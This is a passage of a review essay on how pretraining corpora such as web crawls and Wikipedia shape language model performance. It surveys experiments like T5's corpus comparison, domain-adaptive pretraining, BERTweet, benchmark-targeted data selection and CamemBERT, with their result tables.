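# How the domain of pretraining text shapes what language models do well: web text and encyclopedia text compared

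## Pretraining corpora, the tests run on them, and the question

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict words. People can then use it for other tasks, such as answering questions or sorting messages by tone. The first stage of learning is called pretraining, and the text it uses is the pretraining corpus. Some early models learned mostly from Wikipedia, others from millions of ordinary web pages, and many later ones from blends of web pages, books, code and research papers. The question is whether, and how much, the choice of corpus determines which tasks a model later handles well. The answer matters in practice because pretraining is expensive to repeat.

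### From pretraining to a test score

Pretraining needs no human labels, because a program can hide a word in the text and check the model's guess against the original. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens at random (a token is a word or a piece of one) and had their model recover them from the words on both sides. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 to predict each token from those before it. In both cases, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the right token slightly more probable. BERT came in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion.

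The natural measure of success at this stage is prediction error. Write ℓ for the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token; perplexity, a figure common in the literature, is e raised to the power ℓ. Neither number allows a fair comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, therefore preferred bits per byte:

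BPB = (L_T / L_B) × ℓ / ln 2

Here L_T is the length of the test text in tokens and L_B is its length in bytes. GPT-2's tokenizer produces about 0.293 tokens per byte on the corpus, so a loss of 2.5 would be roughly 1.06 bits per byte, where lower is better.

Most people want a model to do more than predict text, so researchers also score it on downstream tasks, the tests or uses that come after pretraining. They do this mainly through fine-tuning or few-shot testing. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task. For question answering, Devlin and colleagues added only two new vectors, which score each word of a passage as the possible start or end of the answer, and trained them together with all the existing parameters. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in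 *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In few-shot testing, the parameters stay fixed. The tester puts some solved examples (10 to 100 in GPT-3's case) and an unsolved one into the model's input, and treats the model's continuation as its answer. One-shot testing provides a single solved example, and zero-shot testing provides only an instruction.

A fine-tuned model has seen a good deal of text from the task, which may make up for something its pretraining lacked. A few-shot score is therefore probably a more direct measure of what the pretraining corpus supplied.

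### What counts as a domain

A domain is a kind of text, defined by its source (Wikipedia, Reddit, a newspaper), topic (biology, football, tax) or format (an encyclopedia article, a forum thread, a recipe). Writers switch between these senses. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) call Wikipedia "only one possible domain of natural text", while Gao and colleagues value it because it "spans many domains". The two descriptions are compatible because the first refers to format and the second to topic.

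Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, separated topic from genre and measured topics with a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, three of the six largest topics were current news, with a marked emphasis on the United States. Wikipedia had more text about biological species, places, and the plots of books and films. Music and sport were major topics in both. Authorship also differs, since many people write each Wikipedia article, while one person usually writes a web page. An experiment that replaces Wikipedia with web pages therefore changes both the subject matter and the manner of writing, and its result alone cannot show which change caused the effect.

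In what follows, web text means pages from a broad crawl of the internet, usually after some filtering, and encyclopedic text means Wikipedia articles or text written like them. Domain match is the degree to which pretraining text resembles the text of a downstream task. Out-of-domain describes test text of a kind that is absent from, or rare in, the training text, and here one has to say which training text. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on Reddit threads, fine-tunes it on questions about Wikipedia passages, and then tests it on questions about Reddit threads. The test is out-of-domain for the fine-tuning and squarely in-domain for the pretraining. (Some authors also use "domain" for a web address such as nytimes.com. The term for that here is URL domain.)

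### The corpora

English Wikipedia is small by present standards. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) reports 6.5 million articles in the March 2022 version. Devlin and colleagues took about 2.5 billion words of running prose from an earlier version, leaving out lists, tables and headers. Raffel and colleagues used a 16-gigabyte copy without markup or reference sections, and the copy in the Pile is 6.4 gibibytes. "Trained on Wikipedia" can therefore refer to corpora of rather different sizes.

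The Toronto Books Corpus, also called BookCorpus, is often used alongside Wikipedia. It consists of free, self-published e-books from the site Smashwords, nominally 11,038 of them and about 985 million words. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the original files, years after the corpus had come into wide use, and found that only 7,185 of the books were unique. Romance makes up 26% of the collection and fantasy 14%, and there is little nonfiction. Adding the corpus to Wikipedia brings in dialogue and narrative, which encyclopedia articles mostly lack.

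Nearly all large web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive had produced 100 snapshots, amounting to petabytes of data, by mid-2024. Most of the raw text is useless because it consists of menus, error messages, gibberish and repeated paragraphs, so everyone who builds a corpus from Common Crawl has to decide what to remove.

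To build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, Raffel and colleagues filtered the April 2019 snapshot with simple rules. They kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or with any word from a list of obscenities, and removed repeated three-sentence passages. This left 745 gigabytes of English text, more than forty times the size of their copy of Wikipedia. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) later counted 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, against 1.4 trillion tokens in the same snapshot before cleaning. Google's patent search contributes more text than any other website. News sites and Wikipedia also rank high, so web text and encyclopedia text overlap.

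Radford and colleagues relied on users of the discussion site Reddit to select the pages for WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2. They followed 45 million links from posts with at least three "karma", a score based on users' votes. After cleaning, they had slightly over 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes of text. They removed every Wikipedia page because so many tests draw on Wikipedia, and this makes WebText unusually suitable for comparison with encyclopedia text.

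OSCAR sorts Common Crawl pages by language and removes duplicate lines. It has far fewer rules about content than C4 and is used mainly to train models in languages other than English. Penedo and colleagues list a later release, Colossal-OSCAR, at 850 billion tokens in their comparison of web corpora.

Gao and colleagues assembled the Pile, 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, and chose its mixture, meaning the proportion of text from each domain. Filtered Common Crawl pages make up 18%, biomedical papers 14%, and a large collection of books 12%. Wikipedia makes up only 1.5%, even with each article shown to the model three times.

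FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, both from 2024, consist entirely of Common Crawl text selected by a quality filter, an automatic rule or classifier that decides which pages to keep. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used a language model to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, judged by grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text, and kept pages that scored 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens. For DCLM-Baseline, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, started with 240 trillion tokens. After cleaning the text with rules and removing duplicates, they kept the 10% of pages that most resembled two kinds of good text, written instructions with their answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The resulting dataset has 3.8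 trillion tokens, on the order of a thousand times as much text as English Wikipedia.

"Quality" here means resemblance to the text that the filter's makers chose as examples of good writing. For GPT-3, those examples included Wikipedia. Such a filter can shift a web corpus toward encyclopedic writing without adding any encyclopedia articles.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the pretraining data of well-known models. A selection from that table shows how much the early models' data differed.

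| Model | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Dialogue, code and academic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76% | – | 24% | – |
| GPT-2 | – | 100% | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 7% | 90% | 3% | – |
| XLNet | 8% | 89% | 3% | – |
| T5 | under 1% | 99% | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 3% | 82% | 16% | – |
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 1.5% | 38% | 15% | 45.5% |
| LLaMA | 4.5% | 82% | 4.5% | 9% |

Raffel and colleagues trained T5 on C4, and GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile. BERT is the only model in the table trained mainly on an encyclopedia. Within a year of BERT's release, developers had moved to corpora that were at least 90% web text.

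### The tests

Tests differ in where their text comes from and in whether they include the facts the model needs. In reading comprehension, the model is given a passage that contains the answer. In closed-book question answering, there is no passage, so the model has to rely on what it stored during training.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is the standard reading comprehension test based on encyclopedia text. It has about 100,000 questions, which paid online workers wrote about passages from Wikipedia, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. An invented item in the same format would give the model a paragraph about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh, and ask what year it opened. The model would have to pick out "1890" from the paragraph. Without the paragraph, the question would be closed-book and would test what the model remembers from training.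 The usual scores are exact match, which counts only answers identical to the reference, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. The questions are therefore a kind of online writing, hasty and often unpunctuated. TriviaQA collects questions written by quiz enthusiasts. WebQuestions began with the completions that Google suggests for half-typed questions, and its answers come from Freebase, a database of facts about people, places and things. Researchers test models on all three both with supporting text and without it, which is called closed-book testing. An encyclopedia would answer most of the questions, but they aren't written in an encyclopedia's style.

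Tweet classification tasks are at the online end of the range. In these, the model labels a short post by sentiment, emotion, irony or offensiveness. For example, the invented post "third cancelled train this week, great job everyone" should be labeled negative, although its only evaluative word is "great". To label it correctly, the model needs familiarity with how people complain online rather than facts about trains, and Wikipedia's articles contain very little of that kind of writing.

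In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible of four continuations to a short description of an everyday activity. The descriptions come from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles unrelated to Wikipedia. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension on news articles, and MultiRC tests it on passages from several sources, the largest of which is fiction, as Raffel and colleagues note. Both belong to SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that papers often report as a single average. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, with four options each, so guessing earns 25%. It tests the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and encyclopedias, though its text is neither encyclopedic nor conversational.

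### The claim and four views of it

A common claim is that models trained on web pages do best on tasks drawn from online writing, and models trained on Wikipedia do best on encyclopedic questions. Comparing well-known models such as BERT and GPT-2 cannot settle whether this is true. They were trained on different corpora, but they also differ in size, in the amount of training text and in whether they use the text on both sides of a word or only the text before it. Any of these differences could explain a gap in scores. A better test trains the same model in the same way on each corpus. A size-matched comparison, which also uses the same amount of text from each corpus, is better still because Wikipedia's smaller size cannot affect the result.

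Researchers who have looked at the evidence lean toward one of four views, which partly overlap. The first is that the domain of pretraining text does largely shape what a model does well, so developers should choose text that resembles what the model will later process. The second is that variety matters more, because a broad range of web pages prepares a model for more tasks than any single source can, including an encyclopedia. The third is that filtering matters most, because Wikipedia and other hand-picked sources add little to a well-filtered crawl. The fourth is that the amount of text and the training method matter most, and account for much of what people attribute to domain.

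## The case for pretraining on text that resembles the task

Pretraining makes a model better at predicting the kinds of text in its corpus. A model has a fixed number of parameters and limited training time, so time spent on recipes leaves less for football reports. Those who favor domain match conclude that developers who know what a model is for should pretrain it on text that resembles its task. The first well-known evidence, a comparison of whole corpora, was mixed. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, in which researchers chose individual web pages to suit a particular test, provide much stronger support, although the gains often don't extend beyond the chosen tests.

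### The T5 comparison of six corpora

The T5 team pretrained copies of one model design, with about 220 million parameters, on six corpora and then fine-tuned every copy on the same tasks. The corpora were C4, C4 without its cleaning rules, C4 pages from news sites only, pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts (an imitation of WebText), Wikipedia, and Wikipedia with the Toronto Books Corpus. Each copy processed about 34 billion tokens, which meant going through the smallest corpora about eight times. A separate experiment by the team suggests that this repetition did little harm.

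| Pretraining corpus | Size | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match) | ReCoRD (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 68.16 |
| C4 without cleaning | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 68.04 | 78.78 | 61.58 |
| News pages | 35 GB | 83.83 | 72.38 | 80.39 | 73.72 |
| Reddit-filtered pages | 17 GB | 84.03 | 71.40 | 81.42 | 71.36 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.85 | 68.01 | 81.29 | 68.06 |
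| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 73.24 | 82.08 | 68.51 |

(GLUE is an older relative of SuperGLUE, made up mostly of tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences.)

Two results strongly favor matching the pretraining text to the task. On MultiRC, the reading comprehension test that draws most heavily on fiction, exact match rose from 25.78 with C4 to 50.93 with Wikipedia and books. This gain accounts for nearly all of that corpus's lead over C4 on SuperGLUE. On ReCoRD, which uses news articles, pretraining on news pages raised exact match from 68.16 to 73.72. The news comparison is better controlled, because the news pages are a subset of C4 and went through the same cleaning. The ReCoRD gain is also far too large to be chance, since scores had a standard deviation of only 0.38 across repeated C4 runs.

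The result for encyclopedic text is much weaker. Every SQuAD passage comes from Wikipedia, yet pretraining on Wikipedia instead of C4 raised exact match only from 80.88 to 81.29. F1 rose by 0.37, while the standard deviation between repeated C4 runs was 0.23. The Reddit-filtered pages did slightly better than Wikipedia, with an exact match of 81.42. Adding self-published novels to Wikipedia raised exact match to 82.08, which is hard to explain by resemblance to encyclopedia articles.

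On tasks drawn from other sources, pretraining on Wikipedia alone gave lower scores than pretraining on C4, by 1.4 points on GLUE and 3.4 on SuperGLUE. The largest drop within GLUE was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA score was 53.84 with C4 and 45.53 with Wikipedia, and adding the books to Wikipedia raised it to 55.53. Perhaps the dialogue and narrative in novels contain constructions that are rare in encyclopedia articles.

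The T5 team concluded that pretraining on in-domain text can improve performance on a task, but called this "unsurprising but also unsatisfying" for anyone who wants a model that adapts quickly to any domain. They also noted the practical drawback that corpora from one domain tend to be small. They applied their Reddit filter to twelve months of Common Crawl, compared with one month for C4, and still got a corpus about forty times smaller.

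### Continuing pretraining on a domain or a task

A model can learn from broad text first and then from text that matches the task. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Don't Stop Pretraining* with RoBERTa, which had already learned from 160 gigabytes of web pages, news, books and Wikipedia. They resumed its pretraining, with the same exercise of recovering hidden words, on text from one of four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles or Amazon reviews. Each collection held between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and the model went through it once. After this step, which they call domain-adaptive pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on two classification tasks from the same domain.

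An improvement could come from the extra training alone, whatever the text. To check, Gururangan and colleagues also trained models on text from a deliberately unsuitable domain before each task. For example, they used Amazon reviews before biomedical tasks and biomedical papers before review tasks.

They also tried task-adaptive pretraining, a variant that takes much less computing because the extra text is only the task's training examples, without their labels. The model went through these examples 100 times, with different words hidden each time. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs.

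| Task | RoBERTa as it was | After matching domain | After unsuitable domain | After task's own text | After domain, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Purpose of citations (computer science) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Relations between scientific terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
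| Extreme partisanship in news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Topic of news stories | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

The matching domain beat the unsuitable one on all eight tasks. On five of them, the unsuitable text left the model worse than it had been at the start. Extra training of any kind did help on both computer science tasks, but on the citation task the unsuitable text added 3.4 points and the matching text 12.4. (That task has only 139 test examples, and the partisanship task only 65, so their scores are less certain than the others.)

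The benefit depended on how unfamiliar the domain was. Gururangan and colleagues compared the 10,000 most common words in each domain with those in text like RoBERTa's original corpus. News and reviews shared many of these words with that text, while scientific papers shared far fewer. The largest gains came in science. On news, further pretraining made the model slightly worse at recovering hidden words, probably because its original corpus already contained a lot of news.

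Tasks within a domain also differed. When the researchers adapted a model to the text of one biomedical task and then fine-tuned it on the other, it scored 0.6 or 2.2 points lower than a model adapted to and fine-tuned on the same task. For computer science, the losses were 0.2 and 3.3 points. "Biomedical text" is apparently too broad a category to describe what a particular task needs, so the researchers selected text automatically. For each sentence in a task, they searched a million sentences from the domain for the most similar ones and added those to the task's own text. With 500 neighbors per sentence, the model scored 75.5 on the citation task, as good as after a pass through all 48 gigabytes of computer science papers.

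Later work suggests that matching text helps more if it is introduced earlier. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 200 billion tokens, nearly all of them general text. In some runs, the researchers replaced between 0.1% and 5% of the general text with a specialist collection of about 300 million tokens, repeated as needed, that covered written music, mathematical proofs or chemistry. They then fine-tuned the models from runs with and without this replacement on the same collection, to test whether it helps to introduce the collection during pretraining rather than only at fine-tuning.

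Early exposure lowered the final prediction error by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small, but matching them without early exposure took 1.75 times as much pretraining for music and 1.4 times as much for chemistry. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure did better than a 3-billion-parameter model without it. The researchers attribute the modest gain in chemistry to the similarity between chemistry text and the general text.

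This pattern suggests that the choice between web and encyclopedia text has rather small effects. Articles and forum threads are both closer to an ordinary web crawl than musical notation is, so the slight gain from Wikipedia on SQuAD is about what one would expect.

### Models trained on tweets

Pretraining on a matching domain added only 1.4 and 0.4 points on Amazon reviews, which are online writing. Tweets are a harder case because they are short and full of slang, misspellings and hashtags. In *BERTweet*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) used RoBERTa's training procedure to train a model from scratch on 850 million English tweets, about 80 gigabytes. They compared it with RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the same tasks.

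BERTweet, which was pretrained on tweets, beat the RoBERTa model with the same architecture on every test, though RoBERTa was trained on twice as much text. BERTweet's average recall on sentiment was 73.2, against 71.6 for RoBERTa, and its F1 on irony was 74.6, against 71.0. For finding names of people, places and products in one set of tweets, its F1 was 56.5, against 52.2. The only same-sized model to beat BERTweet on any test was XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on Common Crawl, which labeled parts of speech slightly better on one of three datasets (90.4 against 90.1).

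Matching the domain made up for BERTweet's smaller size on some tasks but not others. The larger version of RoBERTa did better at finding names, but at labeling parts of speech it won on only one of three datasets. BERTweet, which was trained on tweets, did better on sentiment and irony, where the writer's tone matters most (74.6 against 73.2 on irony). Nguyen and colleagues also built BERTweet's vocabulary of word pieces from tweets, so part of its advantage may come from how it splits up words like "gonna" rather than from what it learned about them.

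Training on tweets alone did less well in a second experiment. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) assembled seven tweet classification tasks in *TweetEval* and tested three models on them. RoBERTa as released averaged 61.3, a model of the same design trained from scratch on 60 million tweets averaged 61.0, and RoBERTa with further pretraining on those tweets averaged 65.2.

These averages use the run that did best on validation data for each task. Averaging all three runs of each model gives roughly 61.7, 60.9 and 63.8, which halves the gain from further pretraining to about 2 points but leaves the models in the same order. Irony was again the exception, with the model trained only on tweets doing best.

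The two experiments used very different amounts of text, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about training from scratch. Barbieri and colleagues had 3.6 gigabytes of tweets, less than a twentieth of BERTweet's corpus. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was one-fortieth of BERTweet's peak, which is low for a model trained from scratch. Even so, their model came within a point of one trained on 160 gigabytes of general text. Text that resembles the task can substitute for a large amount of other text, but a developer who has only a little of it does better to continue training a general model on it.

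### Selecting web pages to suit a test

The experiments described so far mostly sorted text by its source. Source is a crude guide to content, because a single web crawl contains recipes, forum arguments and pages that read like encyclopedia entries. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, sorts the crawl page by page. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), resembles the search for neighboring sentences five years earlier, but on a much larger scale.

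The researchers started with 24 trillion tokens of lightly filtered Common Crawl text and sampled 10 million pages from it. An embedding model turned each page, and each example question from a test, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar lists. For each question in turn, the researchers ranked the sampled pages by similarity. They then scored page j by its best rank for any question:

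S_j = max_i v(r_ij)

Here r_ij is the rank of page j for question i, and v is a function that gives better ranks higher values. If one question asks which river runs through Vienna, a page about the Danube could score highly because of that question alone. This best-rank rule gave models that averaged 62.2 on ten tests, compared with 58.2 when pages were rewarded for their average relevance to all the questions.

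Comparing every page in the crawl with thousands of questions would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained a small, fast classifier to separate the top 10% of the sample from the rest. They ran it over the whole crawl and kept the highest-scoring pages until they had 10% of the tokens.

Such a search could find pages containing the answers to the test. To prevent this, the researchers used only questions from the tests' training sets and removed text that overlapped with the test questions. Neither precaution made much difference. Using the test questions gave an average of 62.4 instead of 62.3, and leaving the overlapping text in gave 62.5.

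In their most informative experiment, they selected pages for one test at a time. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each. The ten tests included HellaSwag, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and MMLU, and the table shows how selecting pages for each of these four affected performance on the others.

| Pages selected to resemble | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
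|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 56.1 | 33.7 | 19.8 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 28.7 | 54.1 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 48.8 | 23.1 | 42.2 | 58.7 |
| WebQuestions | 46.3 | 41.8 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 53.8 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 53.0 | 56.9 |
| All ten tests | 59.9 | 40.4 | 22.5 | 48.9 | 62.3 |

A model pretrained on pages chosen to resemble TriviaQA's quiz questions scored 48.8 on TriviaQA and 50.4 on HellaSwag. A model pretrained on pages chosen to resemble HellaSwag's descriptions of everyday activities scored 15.6 on TriviaQA and 61.5 on HellaSwag. The 33-point gap on TriviaQA is about forty times the standard deviation between repeated runs. Selecting for HellaSwag also cut the TriviaQA score to less than half the score with no selection.

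Both sets of pages came from the same web crawl, and neither had an encyclopedia added. The models had the same design and the same number of training tokens, so the comparison is very strong evidence that the content of pretraining text shapes what a model does well. It also complicates the common claim about web text and encyclopedic questions, because one set of web text produced a model that answers quiz questions well and the other produced a model that answers them badly.

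The ten tests also fell into groups. Selecting text for TriviaQA helped on WebQuestions, and vice versa, as expected, since both consist of factual questions. HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects, formed another group. Selecting text for one of the three sets of science questions helped on the others and on MMLU. The tests in each group seem to share both subject matter and style, and this experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

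Selecting pretraining data for a target task is now an active line of research. *OPUS* (2026) includes a method that scores web pages by their best match with any benchmark example. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares the activity that texts produce inside a language model instead of comparing the texts themselves.

Even a count of single words captures a good deal of the effect. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a corpus's word frequencies fit those of a test:

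UCE(Q, P) = −Σ_w Q(w) log P(w)

Unigram cross-entropy is −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is the share of word w in the test and P(w) is its share in the corpus. It is low when words that are common in the test are also common in the corpus. The measure ignores word order.

Researchers trained models from scratch on C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu with the same recipe. For models with 3.36 billion parameters, the measure ranked the three corpora correctly on all eight tests they compared. FineWeb-Edu came first on science questions, while C4, the oldest corpus and the most simply filtered, came first on HellaSwag and PIQA.

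Three corpora differ in many ways besides their word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also varied the fit within a single corpus. They ranked DCLM-Baseline's pages by how much each one improved the fit to seven tests, and kept the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them. They ran each setting three times, training every model on 70 billion tokens. Accuracy on the seven tests rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit improvement in the measure of fit. Accuracy on four other tests showed no trend, although their vocabulary overlapped with that of the seven tests about as much as the seven overlapped with one another.

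### Results on tests outside the target

That last result points to the main objection. If matching text improves results only on the tests a developer had in mind, choosing it amounts to teaching to the test and does little for a general-purpose model.

The BETR experiments largely support this. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same crawl. Selecting pages for all ten tests together gave an average of 66.5 on those tests, compared with 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline's filter and 63.3 for no selection. On 39 other benchmarks, however, the model tuned to the ten tests averaged 44.2, no better than the model trained without selection. DCLM-Baseline's filter gave 46.3, and selecting pages that resembled the 39 benchmarks gave 46.4.

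Gains and losses roughly cancel in the average. Compared with no selection, the tuned model did better on language understanding (47.7 against 44.2) and worse on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic (20.8 against 22.5). The results were also more favorable on a second crawl, Nemotron-CC, which includes text that a language model had rephrased. There the tuned model scored 48.5 on the 39 benchmarks, against 45.0 without selection and 50.4 with DCLM-Baseline's filter.

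Defenders of domain match can accept all this, since they predict that a model will improve on tasks that resemble its training text. A company that wants a model for medical records may not care how it does at logic puzzles. For a general-purpose model, developers can choose text that resembles a wider range of tasks. The model trained on pages chosen to resemble the 39 benchmarks averaged 65.0 on the original ten, which were not used to choose the pages. That was about as good as the result with DCLM-Baseline's filter. Adding benchmarks to the target did not improve results on the ten tests until there were more than five, after which results improved steadily. But choosing text to resemble that many tasks is close to choosing text that is useful in general, so the case for match starts to overlap with the case for variety.

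The researchers also used the same method to find web pages that resemble Wikipedia articles. The model trained on those pages averaged 55.9 on the ten tests, compared with 56.0 with no selection. Training on pages that resemble computer code or research papers gave lower averages, 52.3 and 52.6 respectively. The average rose to 60.2 with pages that resemble the examples behind DCLM-Baseline's filter, which are instructions with answers and simple explanations from Reddit.

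However, an average can hide gains on the tests that the selected text most resembles. Selecting for WebQuestions raised the TriviaQA score by 8 points but lowered the average of ten tests by 2, so Wikipedia-like pages may well have helped with factual questions and hurt elsewhere. The result still counts against the idea that encyclopedic writing is good preparation in general. Even for a developer who cares about facts, TriviaQA's quiz questions look like a better guide to useful pages than encyclopedia articles, since selecting for the quiz questions raised the ten-test average to 58.7.

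The value of strict selection also shrinks as training grows. The researchers repeated the ten-test selection on Nemotron-CC, keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the tokens, and trained models of many sizes. With about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, the top 3% was best. At 10²³ operations, they predicted that the top 30% would be. They summarized the trend in a formula:

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

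The best percentage of tokens to keep doubles when the number of operations increases sixteenfold. Apparently, a larger model can learn from text that resembles the task less closely, and it benefits from the variety that a strict filter removes.

How far this trend continues is uncertain. If extrapolated, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, beyond which selecting for a target would be useless. The same kind of fit on the other crawl gave a much slower trend, with an exponent of 0.14, and would not reach 100% until about 10³⁰ operations. Both formulas were fitted to models trained with less than 10²² operations, so neither is a safe guide to models trained with thousands of times more.

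## The case for varied web text over any single source

Those who favor varied pretraining text expect it to work better than text that closely matches the test, even when the test draws on a single source. To answer a question about an encyclopedia article, a model has to understand both the question and the article, and the two are rarely written in the same style. Most of the evidence comes from experiments between 2019 and 2023 on models that are small by present standards. Later work supports the finding that Wikipedia alone makes a poor corpus, but suggests a different reason for the success of varied text.

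### Equal amounts of French web and encyclopedia text

*CamemBERT* (Martin, Muller and colleagues, 2019) compared corpora of equal size, whereas the T5 team had compared corpora of very different sizes. French Wikipedia came to 4 gigabytes, so the CamemBERT team drew random 4-gigabyte samples from two web corpora, CCNet and the lightly filtered French part of OSCAR. CCNet's makers had scored Common Crawl documents with a language model trained on Wikipedia. The CamemBERT team sampled from the best-scoring third, so they expected CCNet to fall between ordinary web text and an encyclopedia.

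They trained a model with 110 million parameters on each sample for 100,000 steps, or about 400 passes through the text, and then fine-tuned it on several tasks. In the inference task, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In parsing, it identifies the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence, and the score is the percentage of words it links correctly. The last column of the table shows the results for a model trained for the same number of steps on all the French text in OSCAR.

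| Task | Source of the test text | Wikipedia, 4 GB | CCNet, 4 GB | OSCAR, 4 GB | OSCAR, 138 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (accuracy) | Many genres, spoken and written | 78.32 | 82.06 | 81.88 | 81.55 |
| Parsing, Spoken | Transcribed speech | 79.61 | 82.09 | 81.97 | 81.18 |
| Parsing, GSD | Blogs, news, reviews, wikis | 93.04 | 93.43 | 93.55 | 93.80 |
| Parsing, Sequoia | Medical text, news, nonfiction, wikis | 92.71 | 93.67 | 93.70 | 94.00 |
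| Parsing, ParTUT | Legal text, news, wikis | 89.67 | 90.98 | 90.28 | 90.56 |
| Finding names (F1) | News | 89.86 | 90.46 | 90.65 | 91.55 |

Models pretrained on either web sample outscored the one pretrained on Wikipedia on every task. The gap was over 3.5 points on inference and about 2.4 on spoken French, but only 0.4 to 1.3 points on the three collections of written French. Martin and colleagues pretrained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences, though the larger ones seem unlikely to be due to it. On inference and spoken French, replacing Wikipedia with web text made several times more difference than increasing the web text from 4 to 138 gigabytes.

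These results fit both views, because someone who favors domain match would also predict that Wikipedia does worst on transcribed speech, which it resembles least. The written collections are a better test, because all three include some wiki text and Wikipedia still came last on them. But they mix that text with news, blogs or legal documents. Martin and colleagues did not test question answering, so their experiment does not test the part of the common claim about encyclopedic questions.

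CCNet contains web text selected because a model trained on Wikipedia could predict it easily, yet a model pretrained on CCNet did as well on spoken French as one pretrained on OSCAR. The advantage of web text therefore probably came more from its range of subjects and authors than from its informality.

### Languages with small Wikipedias

In many languages, Wikipedia is much smaller than the available web text, so a developer has to choose between a little edited prose and a lot of mixed material. Ortiz Suárez, Romary and Sagot (2020), in *A Monolingual Approach to Contextualized Word Embeddings for Mid-Resource Languages*, compared the two in Bulgarian, Catalan, Danish, Finnish and Indonesian. They used ELMo, an older kind of language model that turns each word into a list of numbers (an embedding) reflecting its context, and gave these numbers to a separate parser as input.

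The embeddings from OSCAR gave better parsing than those from Wikipedia on all six test collections, with gains ranging from 0.5 points in Indonesian to 2.4 in Finnish. However, the OSCAR corpora were much larger, at 4.3 to 16 gigabytes, compared with 338 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes for Wikipedia. Each model made ten passes through its corpus, so the OSCAR models also trained for far longer. In Indonesian, the OSCAR model trained for 2.6 million steps and the Wikipedia model for 78,000.

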